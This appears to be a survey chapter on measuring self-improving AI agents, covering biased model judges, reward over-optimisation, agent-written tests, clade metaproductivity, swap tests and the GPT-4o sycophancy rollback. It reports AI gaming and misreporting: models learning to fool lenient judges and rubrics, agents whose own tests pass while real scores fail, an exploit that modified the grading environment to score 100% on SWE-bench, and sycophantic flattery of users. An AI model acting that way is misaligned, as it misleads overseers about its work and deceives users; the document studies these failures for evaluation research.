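All 12 runs scored below the baseline on at least one of the four benchmarks, but this is weak evidence of a real decline. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, about 94% of runs would show at least one decline. Ten of the 12 runs declined on Terminal-Bench, which is less surprising because all 12 share one baseline measurement, and if it was high by chance, every run would look worse.

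One possible cause of the GPQA loss is forgetting, in which training on one kind of task weakens a model's performance on another. Developers often mix in data from earlier tasks to guard against this. But changes to the weights can't be the whole explanation, because GPQA scores also fell in four other runs, by 4.6 to 10.7 points, when GPT-5.6 Sol made the changes from outside and edited only the harness. A harness edit, such as a new instruction or a different way of managing context, can help with one kind of question and hinder another.

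### Telling the problems apart

In all these cases a development score or a targeted ability improved while something else did not, but the remedies differ.

| Problem | Clearest case | Measure that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to the development tasks | RRSI without its regularisers | The transfer ratio, with a valid grader on both sets of tasks |
| A faulty success test | The robot that stopped on the boundary | Completion of the whole task, judged by a different test |
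| Loss of other abilities | The knowledge run in RSI-Env | The change on each of a fixed set of unrelated tasks |

The transfer ratio can't replace the other two measures. If an agent exploits a faulty grader, its gains will appear to transfer well when the same grader scores the new tasks, and a biased model judge can have the same effect. Even a perfect ratio on the intended kind of task doesn't show whether the agent's performance on other kinds has changed.

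Testing in order can help developers locate a problem. If an agent improves on its development tasks but not on fresh tasks of the same kind, it has probably overfit. If it improves on both but people find its work no better, the developers should first examine the test used to measure success. If it does its intended work better but users with other needs complain, the developers should check whether it has lost abilities.

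A set of 160 tasks can be enough to check for a lost ability. If the old and new versions get different results on 10% of the tasks, a 5-point loss is about two standard errors from zero. Each ability needs its own set of about that size, because a gain in one ability can offset a loss in another when the scores are averaged.

### When a narrow gain is enough

A company whose agent only repairs bugs in one product needs it to repair next month's bugs in that product, not to score better on SWE-bench Pro. The relevant audit uses fresh bugs from the same codebase (level G1), preferably the most recent ones, because they most resemble future work. A low transfer ratio to other companies' software is useful to anyone who wants to copy the agent, but it is no reason for this company to reject it.

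The gain on the work that matters, compared with the cost of getting it, is a better basis for choosing an agent than the highest ratio. An agent that gains 5 points on its development tasks and 5 on an outside benchmark has a ratio of 1. MGM's agent gained twice as many points on SWE-bench Pro, but its ratio there is only 0.24.

A narrow improvement becomes a problem when the agent does work that the audit doesn't test. If the company also uses its bug-fixing agent to answer customers' questions, it should test those answers before promoting each new version. It could keep the older version for those questions if it can reliably send each request to the right version. It also has to repeat the audit when the work changes, for instance after a move to a new programming language.

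Even a single-purpose agent needs a valid success test. The robot's developers wanted progress on one target task, so poor results on other tasks would have mattered little to them, but the robot never completed the target task with any of the accepted changes.

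## A language model as the judge of progress

The risk of a biased grader reporting false gains is greatest with a model judge, meaning a language model or learned scorer that grades another system's output. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies, and in 34 of them a model judge or the system's own judgement helped guide development.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied a model that graded its own answers to school arithmetic problems. After training, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, but the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

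### The self-play experiment

Zhou used GSM8K, a set of word problems with whole-number answers, and a small open model called Qwen3-4B. Each of the two training rounds had three steps:

1. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 practice problems.
2. The same model graded those answers without seeing the correct ones.
3. For each problem, the training method paired an accepted answer with a rejected one. It then adjusted the model's weights to make answers like the accepted one more likely.

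An audit compared the model's final answers on 1,319 separate problems with the official solutions. It played no part in training, and the judge never received its results.

Averaged over three runs, the judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the model's accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The optimism gap, which is the change in pass rate minus the change in accuracy, is about 23 points. The judge was already far too lenient before training, when its pass rate exceeded the model's accuracy by 51 points.

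Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by having the model answer without step-by-step reasoning. When the models could reason, they started with 76% to 88% of answers correct, and the pass rate after training exceeded accuracy by only 9 to 13 points. A pass rate can't go above 100%, so it can exceed accuracy by at most the share of tasks the agent fails. That limit is 16 points for an agent that solves 84% of its tasks and 80 points for one that solves 20%. A lenient judge can therefore overstate accuracy most on tasks that the agent usually fails.

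The effect doesn't appear in every run. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, with no significant change in accuracy. The other two runs showed no inflation.

### How selection finds a judge's errors

A judge's pass rate has two parts:

pass rate = accuracy × (share of correct answers accepted) + (1 − accuracy) × (share of wrong answers accepted)

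In one of the Qwen runs, the judge accepted 96% of correct answers both before and after training, but the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 91%. The increase in accepted wrong answers accounts for nearly all of the rise in the pass rate.

The training step explains why. At the starting rates, about 72% of the answers the judge accepted were wrong. In many training pairs, both answers must therefore have been wrong, and the preferred one differed only in that the judge had accepted it. Training on these pairs made wrong answers that the judge accepts more common.

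The judge could also have become more lenient, since its own weights were changing. To test this, Zhou had the original, untrained judge grade the answers to 128 problems. The share of wrong answers it accepted still rose from 65% to 89%, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. They were shorter on average and neatly structured, but the arithmetic was wrong. When Zhou rewarded exact matches instead of the judge's approval, the inflation disappeared and accuracy rose by 3 points.

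Selection can have the same effect without any training. Zhou had a smaller model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and had the judge pick the best. When the judge's options increased from one program to 16, the gap between its pass rate and the true success rate grew from 20 to 59 percentage points, while the share of chosen programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. A self-improvement loop that keeps whichever version a judge prefers selects in much the same way.

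*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. Grading the same output several times averages out the noise but leaves the bias. Subtracting the old score from the new one would remove the bias if it were the same for every output, but judges overrate some kinds of output more than others, and selecting for high scores favours those kinds.

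### When a second grader has the same bias

An obvious remedy is to audit the agent with a different judge. Chen and colleagues show that this works only to the extent that the second judge makes different errors. They write the two scores for a version of the agent as:

development score = u + b + ε

audit score = u + λb + ξ

Here u is true quality, b is the development judge's bias towards that version, and ε and ξ are the remaining errors. The number λ (lambda) is the share of the bias that the auditing grader has too. It is 1 if the same judge grades the audit in the same way, and 0 if the auditor's errors are unrelated to b. If ξ averages zero for every version the loop could select, then:

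expected audited gain − expected true gain = λ × expected change in b

Suppose the loop raises the pass rate by 0.22 through bias alone, roughly as in Zhou's experiment. A second grader that shares half of that bias (λ = 0.5) would show a gain of 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.11 even though the agent hasn't improved. Adding held-out tasks wouldn't remove this error, and the error can grow over a run. With the same λ, if each promotion adds at least 2 percentage points of bias, ten promotions add at least 10 points to the audited gain.

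Zhou's results allow a rough estimate of λ for several graders. Other models graded the same answers from one run, in which accuracy fell by about 0.7 points, so any gain they reported was false. The last two columns below are calculated from the acceptance rates Zhou published.

| Grader | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after | Reported gain (points) | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
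| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65.1% | 90.6% | 20.2 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 19.3 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 15.2 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 12.1 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 4.8 | 0.26 |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, which must all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% | 6.6 | 0.35 |

The larger Qwen models had most of the smaller one's bias. Llama's low figure overstates how good a judge it is, because it comes partly from a second fault, rejecting more correct answers than before. The panel's figure is unstable, but its average over all three runs implies a λ of about 0.75.

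Choosing a judge from another model family therefore doesn't guarantee a low λ. The prompt also matters. On the coding problems, a strict prompt made Llama's pass rate 11 points too low, while a lenient one made it 72 points too high for the same programs.

Using the panel as the training reward made the problem worse, because the model learned to satisfy all three judges. The share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share that Qwen3-14B accepted rose from 56% to 85%, even though it was not used in the reward.

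### Reward models since 2022

Gao and colleagues found the same effect in their 2022 reward-model experiments. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement, and smaller models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters as proxies for it. The large model's score rose and then fell.

Under reinforcement learning, the gain in the large model's score followed d(α − β log d), where d again measures distance from the original model. This curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Larger proxies and more training data gave better results, but a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect on the large model's score as stopping early.

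Gao and colleagues caution that reward models may have correlated errors. If the large model shared some of the proxies' bias, its score would have overstated the true gain, and human approval could have peaked sooner.

Later experiments have found the same pattern with newer models. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their formula also accounts for how much preference data the proxy was trained on, and explains 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports over-optimisation with other training methods and with selection among finished answers.

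*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) used simulations to test Gao and colleagues' prediction that collecting fresh feedback in stages would help. Over-optimisation shrank as the reward model was updated, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared.

Many developers now give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that it marks as met or unmet. Rubrics make a grade easier to inspect, but an agent can still game them. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites evidence that models learn to meet a rubric's literal criteria while the overall quality of their work falls. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that one research team saw models add long self-evaluations that fooled the grader.

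### Solving the problem before judging

Zhou's most effective remedy was to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's. The judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when it was only told to recompute the answer, but 1.2% when it had to write down its own first, even though it could still see the candidate's answer.

A judge that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. In a further experiment, Zhou hid the candidate's answer until the judge had solved the problem, then used the judge's verdict as the training reward. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, which prevented false progress, but accuracy stayed nearly flat.

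The remedy requires a judge that can do the task. On the coding problems, it cut the error of an 8-billion-parameter judge from 38 points to 23 but raised that of a 1.7-billion-parameter judge from 59 to 64. Some of the benefit may also come from extra computation, since the independent solver in the Gemma experiment could write 2,048 tokens and the ordinary judge only 256. The remedy also needs a definite answer to compare, which an essay or a software design doesn't have.

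### Loops that change their own judge

A fixed judge may become too weak as the agent improves, so some systems develop the judge as well. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) divides a run into epochs. Within an epoch, one judge scores every agent while the system develops possible replacements and tests them on a fixed set of human or objective labels. A replacement takes over only if its estimated score on those labels is higher than the current judge's. The system then erases all scores that depended on the old judge, because they reflect a different standard.

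In one experiment, the agents wrote proofs for mathematical olympiad problems. No benchmark could grade new proofs automatically, but the graders could be tested against human grades for existing proofs. Chen and colleagues point out that this fixed set of human grades makes successive graders comparable but doesn't show that the agents' new work is getting better. A grader may be accurate on the existing proofs and still overrate new ones that the loop selected because the grader scored them highly.

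In the final results, the choice of graders changed which prover scored higher. A panel of three graders, one of which came from the system itself, gave the evolved prover an average of 4.33 out of 7 and a human-engineered prover 4.07. Without the system's own grader, the evolved prover scored 4.03 and the human-engineered one 4.08.

If the three graders had equal weight, the system's own grader must have given the evolved prover about 4.9 and the human-engineered one about 4.1. The other two graders scored the provers almost equally. The standard errors are about 0.4, so even the full panel's result doesn't establish that the evolved prover is better. But the system's grader was the most accurate of those tested on human-graded proofs, so the gap in its scores may reflect a real advantage. Humans would need to grade the new proofs to settle the question.

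In a second experiment, the agents wrote scientific papers, and a panel of four model reviewers accepted 40.5% of the evolved writer's papers, compared with 21.8% of the baseline's. Without the system's own reviewer, the rates were 43.7% and 25.7%, so the lead doesn't depend on that reviewer. But no human reviewed the papers, and the four model reviewers' acceptance rates for the evolved writer ranged from 5% to 86%.

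A developer who changes the judge should be able to see what changed. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a system that labels each existing check as kept, modified or removed, and records any new ones. One agent then builds an example that should pass, and another examines whether the example really completes the task.

### Tests written by the agent

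An agent that writes its own tests controls the standard for its work. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write programs to play five Atari games. Over ten rounds, each model could revise both its program and its tests. The researchers measured the programs' real scores in hidden games, where the controls sometimes behaved differently.

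All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on their own tests, yet 15 did worse than random play. GPT-5.5's program for Seaquest had a perfect score on its own tests but scored zero in the hidden games. Six of the 15 were in Pong, where random play scores only 0.3 points above the minimum, so those programs were hardly worse than random, but their near-perfect test scores were still clearly wrong.

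Stricter rules for the tests didn't solve the problem. Guo and colleagues tried two rules separately in the game Breakout. One allowed only changes that strengthened the tests, and the other required each program to beat a trivial opponent. Under each rule, four of six models finished with lower real scores than with no rule.

The researchers then added a hidden audit that compared each new program with the current one. The audit rejected programs that were clearly worse, and the model could see only whether its change was accepted. Average real scores in Breakout rose for all six models, with Gemini-3-Flash's rising from 7.9 to 30.0. When the models could also see the audit scores, five did worse than with the hidden audit and one did the same.

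In a comparison of four models with equal numbers of proposals, most of the gain from the hidden audit came from being able to reject a change and keep the old program. The average score was 7.7 with no protection and 15.4 with the audit. A rule that used the agent's own tests but restored the previous version after a rejection reached 13.9.

### Where no exact check exists

Despite these problems, developers often have no practical alternative to a model judge. A test can show that a program gives the right output, but not that a legal memo is persuasive or a research plan is sensible. Experts can assess such work, but rarely hundreds of times a night. Of the 25 studies in the census that included open-ended work, one used only human graders for its audit, four used only a model judge, fifteen combined several kinds of grader, and five reported no audit.

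An imperfect judge can also guide real improvement. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the large model's score rose before it fell. When Iacob and colleagues added a code-reviewing model to a search for better coding agents, the resulting agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% without the reviewer. Executable tests measured that gain, so the reviewer's bias can't explain it.

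This suggests using the model judge for frequent decisions during development and a more trustworthy grader for a smaller audit. If the bug-fixing company wants its agent to write clearer explanations, a model judge can compare every new version. Engineers can then grade a random sample of explanations from the promoted versions.

### Validating the judge on new outputs

Developers often validate a judge by comparing its grades with those of experts before the loop starts. That result can go out of date as the agent changes. Chen and colleagues recommend comparing the judge's grades on outputs produced after optimisation with expert grades or an executable check of the same property.

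Zhou's figures show how badly an old validation can mislead. If a developer knows how often the judge accepts correct and wrong answers, the pass rate gives an estimate of accuracy:

accuracy = (pass rate − share of wrong accepted) / (share of correct accepted − share of wrong accepted)

In one run, the pass rate after training was 91.8%. With the acceptance rates from before training, the formula gives (91.8 − 65.1) / (96.4 − 65.1), or 85%. With the rates from after training, it gives (91.8 − 90.6) / (96.5 − 90.6), or 20%, which is the true figure.

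Even with up-to-date rates, the correction is sensitive to small errors at this stage. The judge now accepts correct answers only 5.9 percentage points more often than wrong ones, so an error of one point in the pass rate changes the estimate by 17 points. Counting correct answers directly in the experts' sample is more reliable. With 200 randomly chosen outputs, the 95% margin of error is at most about 7 points.

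The bug-fixing company could draw its sample from the current agent's explanations, including some that the judge rejected, and hide the judge's grades from the engineers. It should record how often the judge accepts good explanations and, separately, how often it accepts bad ones. Overall agreement can be misleading, because a judge that accepts everything agrees with the engineers 95% of the time if 95% of the explanations are good.

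A second model can provide a cheaper warning between expert reviews. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests the current model every 20 training steps on tasks unlike those used in training. The training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both grade the answers, and the paper tracks the difference between their scores and the share of criteria that only the training judge marks as met. The paper acknowledges that the stronger judge isn't ground truth. If the stronger judge's score falls while the training judge's score rises, something is probably wrong, but a rise in both could still come from a bias they share.

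The reference check needs scrutiny too, even when it is executable. *Veritas* (2026) cites an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. The official graders ran their tests in an environment that the agent or its code could modify, and relied on the output. An engineer who read a few of the submitted solutions would probably have noticed that they fixed nothing.

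## Tests of the ability to improve

Even a perfect grader measures only how well an agent does its tasks. A developer planning another month of self-improvement also needs to know which agent will produce the best successors, and it may not be the one with the highest score. Wang and colleagues studied this with the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), a system whose coding agents edit their own code, and found that an agent's benchmark score was only weakly correlated with the best score among its descendants.

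### Judging an agent by its descendants

HGM builds on two earlier systems. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which Robeyns and colleagues published in 2025, always edits the highest-scoring agent so far. Zhang and colleagues assume that a better coder is better at modifying itself, so their Darwin Gödel Machine also favours high scorers, though less strictly.

An agent with a high score can still be a poor starting point for further improvement. For example, its code may be so tangled that almost every edit breaks something, while a lower-scoring agent with simpler code keeps improving for many generations.

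HGM therefore judges an agent by its clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Wang and colleagues define an agent's clade-level metaproductivity (CMP) as the expected score of the best member of its clade at the end of the run:

CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)], where a′ ranges over the final clade of agent a

U(a′) is the share of tasks that agent a′ solves, and E is the average over all the ways the rest of the run could go. Suppose an agent solves 40% of its tasks. If its best descendant would solve 50% in half of the possible runs and 70% in the other half, the agent's CMP is 60%. The formula applies if the system can recognise its best agent at the end of the run. If it can't, the score of the agent it would choose replaces the maximum.

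Wang and colleagues prove that a system with access to exact CMP values could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. They assume that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that every self-modification uses the same amount of resources and that the Gödel machine's proofs use none. No real system has the exact values, so HGM has to estimate them.

### Estimating metaproductivity during a run

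The estimate pools test results across the clade:

estimated CMP = tasks solved by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade

Suppose agent X solves 12 of 20 tasks and its two children solve 8 of 20 each, while agent Y solves 9 of 20 and its children solve 13 and 14. X has a higher score than Y, 60% against 45%, but Y's clade has a higher success rate, with 36 successes in 60 attempts (60%) against 28 in 60 (47%). HGM is therefore more likely to choose Y as the next parent.

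HGM chooses which agent to edit partly at random. It draws a number for each agent from a distribution centred near the agent's estimated CMP, then edits the agent with the highest number. The distribution is wide for a clade with few results, which gives that clade a chance of being chosen. The distribution narrows as the budget runs out.

HGM also tests agents one task at a time, mostly choosing agents that have done well, whereas the older systems test each new agent on a whole batch. It creates another agent only if the number of agents is no higher than the number of completed tests raised to the power 0.6. After 800 tests, this rule allows about 55 agents, with an average of about 15 tests each. A score on 15 tasks has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so pooling results across related agents helps considerably.

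The pooled figure averages over the clade, whereas CMP depends on the clade's best member. Testing strong agents more often reduces this difference because it gives them more weight in the average.

### How well the estimate predicts

Wang and colleagues analysed the search trees after the runs finished. For each agent, they found the highest success rate among its descendants, excluding the agent itself. They then calculated how closely the measure each method used to choose parents correlated with that rate.

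The guide for SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine was the agent's own score. For HGM, it was the pooled success rate of the agent's descendants, excluding the whole branch that contained the best one. Including that branch would have made the result part of its own prediction.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified, weighted | SWE-bench Verified, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
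| SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| HGM | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

The weighted correlations give more influence to predictions that rest on more tests. HGM leads in every column, but its unweighted lead on SWE-bench Verified is small.

These figures don't show that the estimate can predict later results, because it comes from the finished tree and may include relatives that HGM created and tested after the best descendant. The correlation therefore shows that different branches of a family tend to have similar success rates. A stricter check would record every estimate partway through a run and compare each one with the performance of the descendants that appear later.

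Noise may also partly explain why the correlation for an agent's own score is weak. If the true correlation were 0.8 and half the variance in measured scores came from error, the measured correlation would be about 0.57. Coding ability and the ability to produce good successors may therefore be more closely related than they appear in the table.

### Results and costs

Wang and colleagues ran all three methods from the same starting agent, with a limit of 800 tests each. They used 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks and a similar number from Polyglot.

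| Method | SWE-bench Verified | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

HGM solved two more tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench Verified and apparently two more on Polyglot, where the percentages fit a set of 59 tasks. Each method was also scored on the same tasks that guided its search, so these are development scores.

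The saving in computing time is much larger, but it is weak evidence for CMP because HGM starts a new test or edit as soon as a processor is free, which leaves fewer of its allocated hours idle. To isolate CMP's contribution, the researchers would need an otherwise identical version of HGM that chose parents by their own scores. The experiments cost about $5,000, including the runs of the two older methods.

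In a larger run, HGM used 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the final agent on tasks from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, leaving out those that also appear in Verified. It scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent, so the transfer ratio was about 0.65. The human-built SWE-agent, using the same model, solved one fewer task and scored 39.6%. These results are good evidence that the final agent is better at coding tasks than the starting agent, but they don't show that it is better at making improvements.

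### Two explanations for a rising curve

A high CMP doesn't prove that an agent is good at improving code either. Children inherit their parent's code, so a clade may do well because its founder was skilled at editing code or because the founder's code was easy to improve.

The same ambiguity affects an ordinary development curve. If the bug-fixing company lets its improver edit both itself and the agent, faster gains may come from a better improver or from an agent that has become easier to improve.

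Chen and colleagues give an example in which two versions of an agent, A and B, both score zero. Any improver raises A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. If a run pairs the earlier improver with A and the later one with B, the later improver appears better by 0.7, although the two are equally good.

The gains from that run would look the same if the later improver really were better:

| Explanation | Earlier improver on A | Later improver on A | Earlier improver on B | Later improver on B |
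|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is easier to improve | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The later improver is better | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The run shows only that the earlier improver gains 0.1 on A and the later one gains 0.8 on B, which is true under both explanations. Comparing versions with equal scores doesn't help, because A and B both score zero. Repeating the run doesn't help either if the earlier improver always works on A and the later one on B.

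Gains can also understate the improver's ability. They shrink as an agent approaches the limit of what it can do, even if the improver is getting better.

Chen and colleagues prove the general result for loops in which the agent's state, including its history, fully determines the improver. That may not hold in real loops, where random edits can produce different improvers for the same agent. Assigning improvers to agents at random would supply the missing comparisons.

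The amount of work per round can also change. One of HGM's agents rewrote itself to make several modifications in a single step, so its gain per step could rise even if the individual modifications were no better.

### The swap test

A swap test tries the missing pairs directly. Let g(s, I) be the expected audited gain when improver I works on system s with a fixed budget. The test estimates g(s, later improver) − g(s, earlier improver) for the same s. The bug-fixing company could run it as follows:

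1. Save the improver from round 1 and the improver from round 20.
2. Choose one version of the bug-fixing agent and make two identical copies, including its memory and tools.
3. Give each improver one copy, with the same budget for model calls, computing time and test runs.
4. Repeat both runs several times, because one lucky edit can decide a single run.
5. Test the resulting agents on bugs that neither improver has used, and compare the average gains.

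The result applies to the chosen starting agent. An improver that is good at fixing a weak agent may be no better than other improvers at refining a strong one, so a general claim requires tests with several starting agents.

A swap test must keep everything except the improver identical, which is difficult. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that agents can also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes. One of its experiments moved an evolved improver to new tasks but also moved the evolved task agent, so Chen and colleagues don't count it as a swap test. They also exclude another system, SwarmRSI, because its inherited research notes contained parts of solutions that it could reuse on the new tasks.

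### STOP, MetaRSI and AIDE²

The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), which Zelikman and colleagues published in 2024, improves a program that improves other programs. The researchers gave the original improver and its self-improved successor the same tasks and the same initial solution. The successor did better with GPT-4 but not with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, a result that Chen and colleagues record as mixed. The successor's advantage may therefore depend on the model that runs it, so a developer who changes the model should repeat the test.

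*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer gain. The system can change its training data, harness and model weights. A scheduler chooses the order of these changes, and a separate agent revises the scheduler's instructions after each round of improvement, or "term". The researchers ran one term with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and made two copies of the resulting system. The original improver then worked on one copy and the updated improver on the other, with equal budgets.

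The updated improver added an average of 7.2 points across four benchmarks, compared with 4.9 for the original. Its advantage ranged from 1.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 to 3.3 points on AIME. The scores are averages over five runs, more than most studies of self-improvement report, but the AIME set has only 60 problems, so the advantage there is about two problems per run.

Two details limit the conclusion. The equal budgets cover the second term but not the resources used to update the improver, which Tan and colleagues count separately. The updated improver had also learned from the record of the term that produced this starting system, so its advantage could come partly from familiarity with the system's remaining faults. A swap test on an unrelated starting system would check this.

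Srikanth and colleagues call their swap test for AIDE² an ignition test because they expect self-improvement to accelerate only if a discovered agent is better at running the improvement loop than the agent that discovered it. They ran the test six times, for 50 steps each, always starting from version 47 of the research agent. Version 47 was also the improver in three of the runs, and the human-engineered agent that had driven the original run was the improver in the other three.

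The final private grades averaged 0.780 for version 47 and 0.782 for the human-engineered agent. Version 47 neared its final level after about 20 steps, and the human-engineered agent after about 40. Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive and claim no advantage for either agent. The runs do show that version 47 can drive the loop without an obvious loss of performance.

Unlike the other two tests, this one compares the discovered agent with an agent that is not an earlier version of it, the human-engineered one. It therefore measures whether AIDE² has produced an improver better than its maker. That is a demanding standard, because Weco's engineers had worked on the human-engineered agent for two years. The outcome measure is also weaker than in the other tests, because the private grade is a development score. A full audit would test all six final agents on external benchmarks,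 which Srikanth and colleagues considered too expensive.

A firm answer could require many runs. Suppose final grades vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. With three runs for each improver, the difference between the averages would have a standard error of 0.008, four times the observed difference. Reducing that error to 0.002 would take 50 runs for each improver. A single 50-step run would take about four days at the pace of the original run, which made 99 proposals in eight days.

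### Comparing an evolving improver with a frozen one

Many studies instead run the whole loop twice, once with an improver that can change and once with one that stays fixed. Of the 26 studies in the census that claimed a better improver, seven used this design. Another seven ran swap tests, though three of those did not state that the budgets were equal. Nine made other comparisons, such as freezing the evaluator, and three made no comparison.

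Comparing an evolving improver with a frozen one shows whether letting the improver change is worthwhile over a whole run. A swap test shows whether a later improver is better than an earlier one at improving the same system. The two results can disagree. An evolving improver may win because an early edit led to an agent that was easy to improve, even though later versions of the improver are no more skilled. An improver may also become more skilled and still lose because it used half the budget to improve itself.

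The bug-fixing company needs the frozen comparison to decide whether to let its improver edit itself. To choose between two existing improvers for a new product, it needs a swap test, preferably with the new product's agent as the starting system.

MetaRSI provides both kinds of evidence. Over five terms, the system gained 26.2 points with updates to the improver and 20.7 without them. The gap widened in every term, and Tan and colleagues describe the result as compounding.

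The gain per term fell on both paths. The updated improver's advantage was 2.3 points in the second term but only 0.7 points in the fifth, when its path gained 1.4 points and the other gained 0.7. Its total lead kept growing, but the figures don't support the stronger claim that its advantage per term keeps increasing.

They don't refute it either, because after the second term the two improvers were working on different systems, and the one with updates had less room for improvement. It would take repeated swap tests to tell whether later updates still made the improver better.

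### Descendants' scores as a leading indicator

Within a run, CMP is a sensible guide to which agent to edit next. However, it predicts only the best score that a lineage will reach on the benchmark used in the search, not the quality of the agents' work on other tasks. In the Mendel Gödel Machine experiments, HGM's best agent gained 27 points on Polyglot but none on SWE-bench Pro.

The estimate also takes time to become informative. Until an agent has children, its estimated CMP is just its own score, because there are no other results to pool. That early score tends to be too high, because HGM runs many tests in parallel and easy tasks tend to finish first. Wang and colleagues saw many agents succeed on their first ten tasks, after which their scores dropped quickly. The bias had almost disappeared after 50 tests.

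In the SWE-bench comparison, HGM used about 0.65 CPU-hours per test, including the time it spent creating agents. Testing two clades 100 times each would therefore take about 130 CPU-hours. Even if the results were independent, the difference between the two success rates would have a standard error of about 7 points. HGM already runs these tests for its search, so calculating the estimate from them takes almost no extra computation.

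Pooling does not remove the benchmark's systematic faults, such as flawed tests or memorised answers, because they affect every agent in the clade. It can also spread a fault. An agent that exploits the grader raises the estimated CMP of all its ancestors, so HGM gives that lineage more children, which inherit the exploit.

A company that keeps only one current version of its agent has no other lineages to compare, so it would have to develop several versions in parallel to use descendants' scores. For a similar cost, it could instead run a swap test, which separates the improver's skill from the quality of the starting agent.

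## User approval and the GPT-4o update

A swap test needs audit tasks with results that somebody can grade, but much of an assistant's everyday work has no such results. Developers can instead look at users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and at whether users come back. OpenAI relied on such signals in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right.

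People designed, tested and released this update, so it was not self-improvement. But agents that learn from use rely on the same signals, and a promotion rule based on users' approval would also have accepted the update.

### Five days in April

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), the company began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

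In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. The GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

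A small change in the weights on the reward signals can have a large effect. Suppose one answer corrects the user and another agrees with a mistake. The correction scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while the agreeable answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal counts for 20% of the total, the correction scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If it counts for 50%, the agreeable answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65. Once the thumbs signal counts for more than a third of the total, training pushes the model towards agreement.

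In its shorter first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI says it ordinarily uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to teach its models, so this kind of signal was probably not new. The company blames the sycophancy on the update's focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that people inside the company reached the same diagnosis, that training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

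### What each measure showed before release

| Measure | What OpenAI examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed test sets for mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
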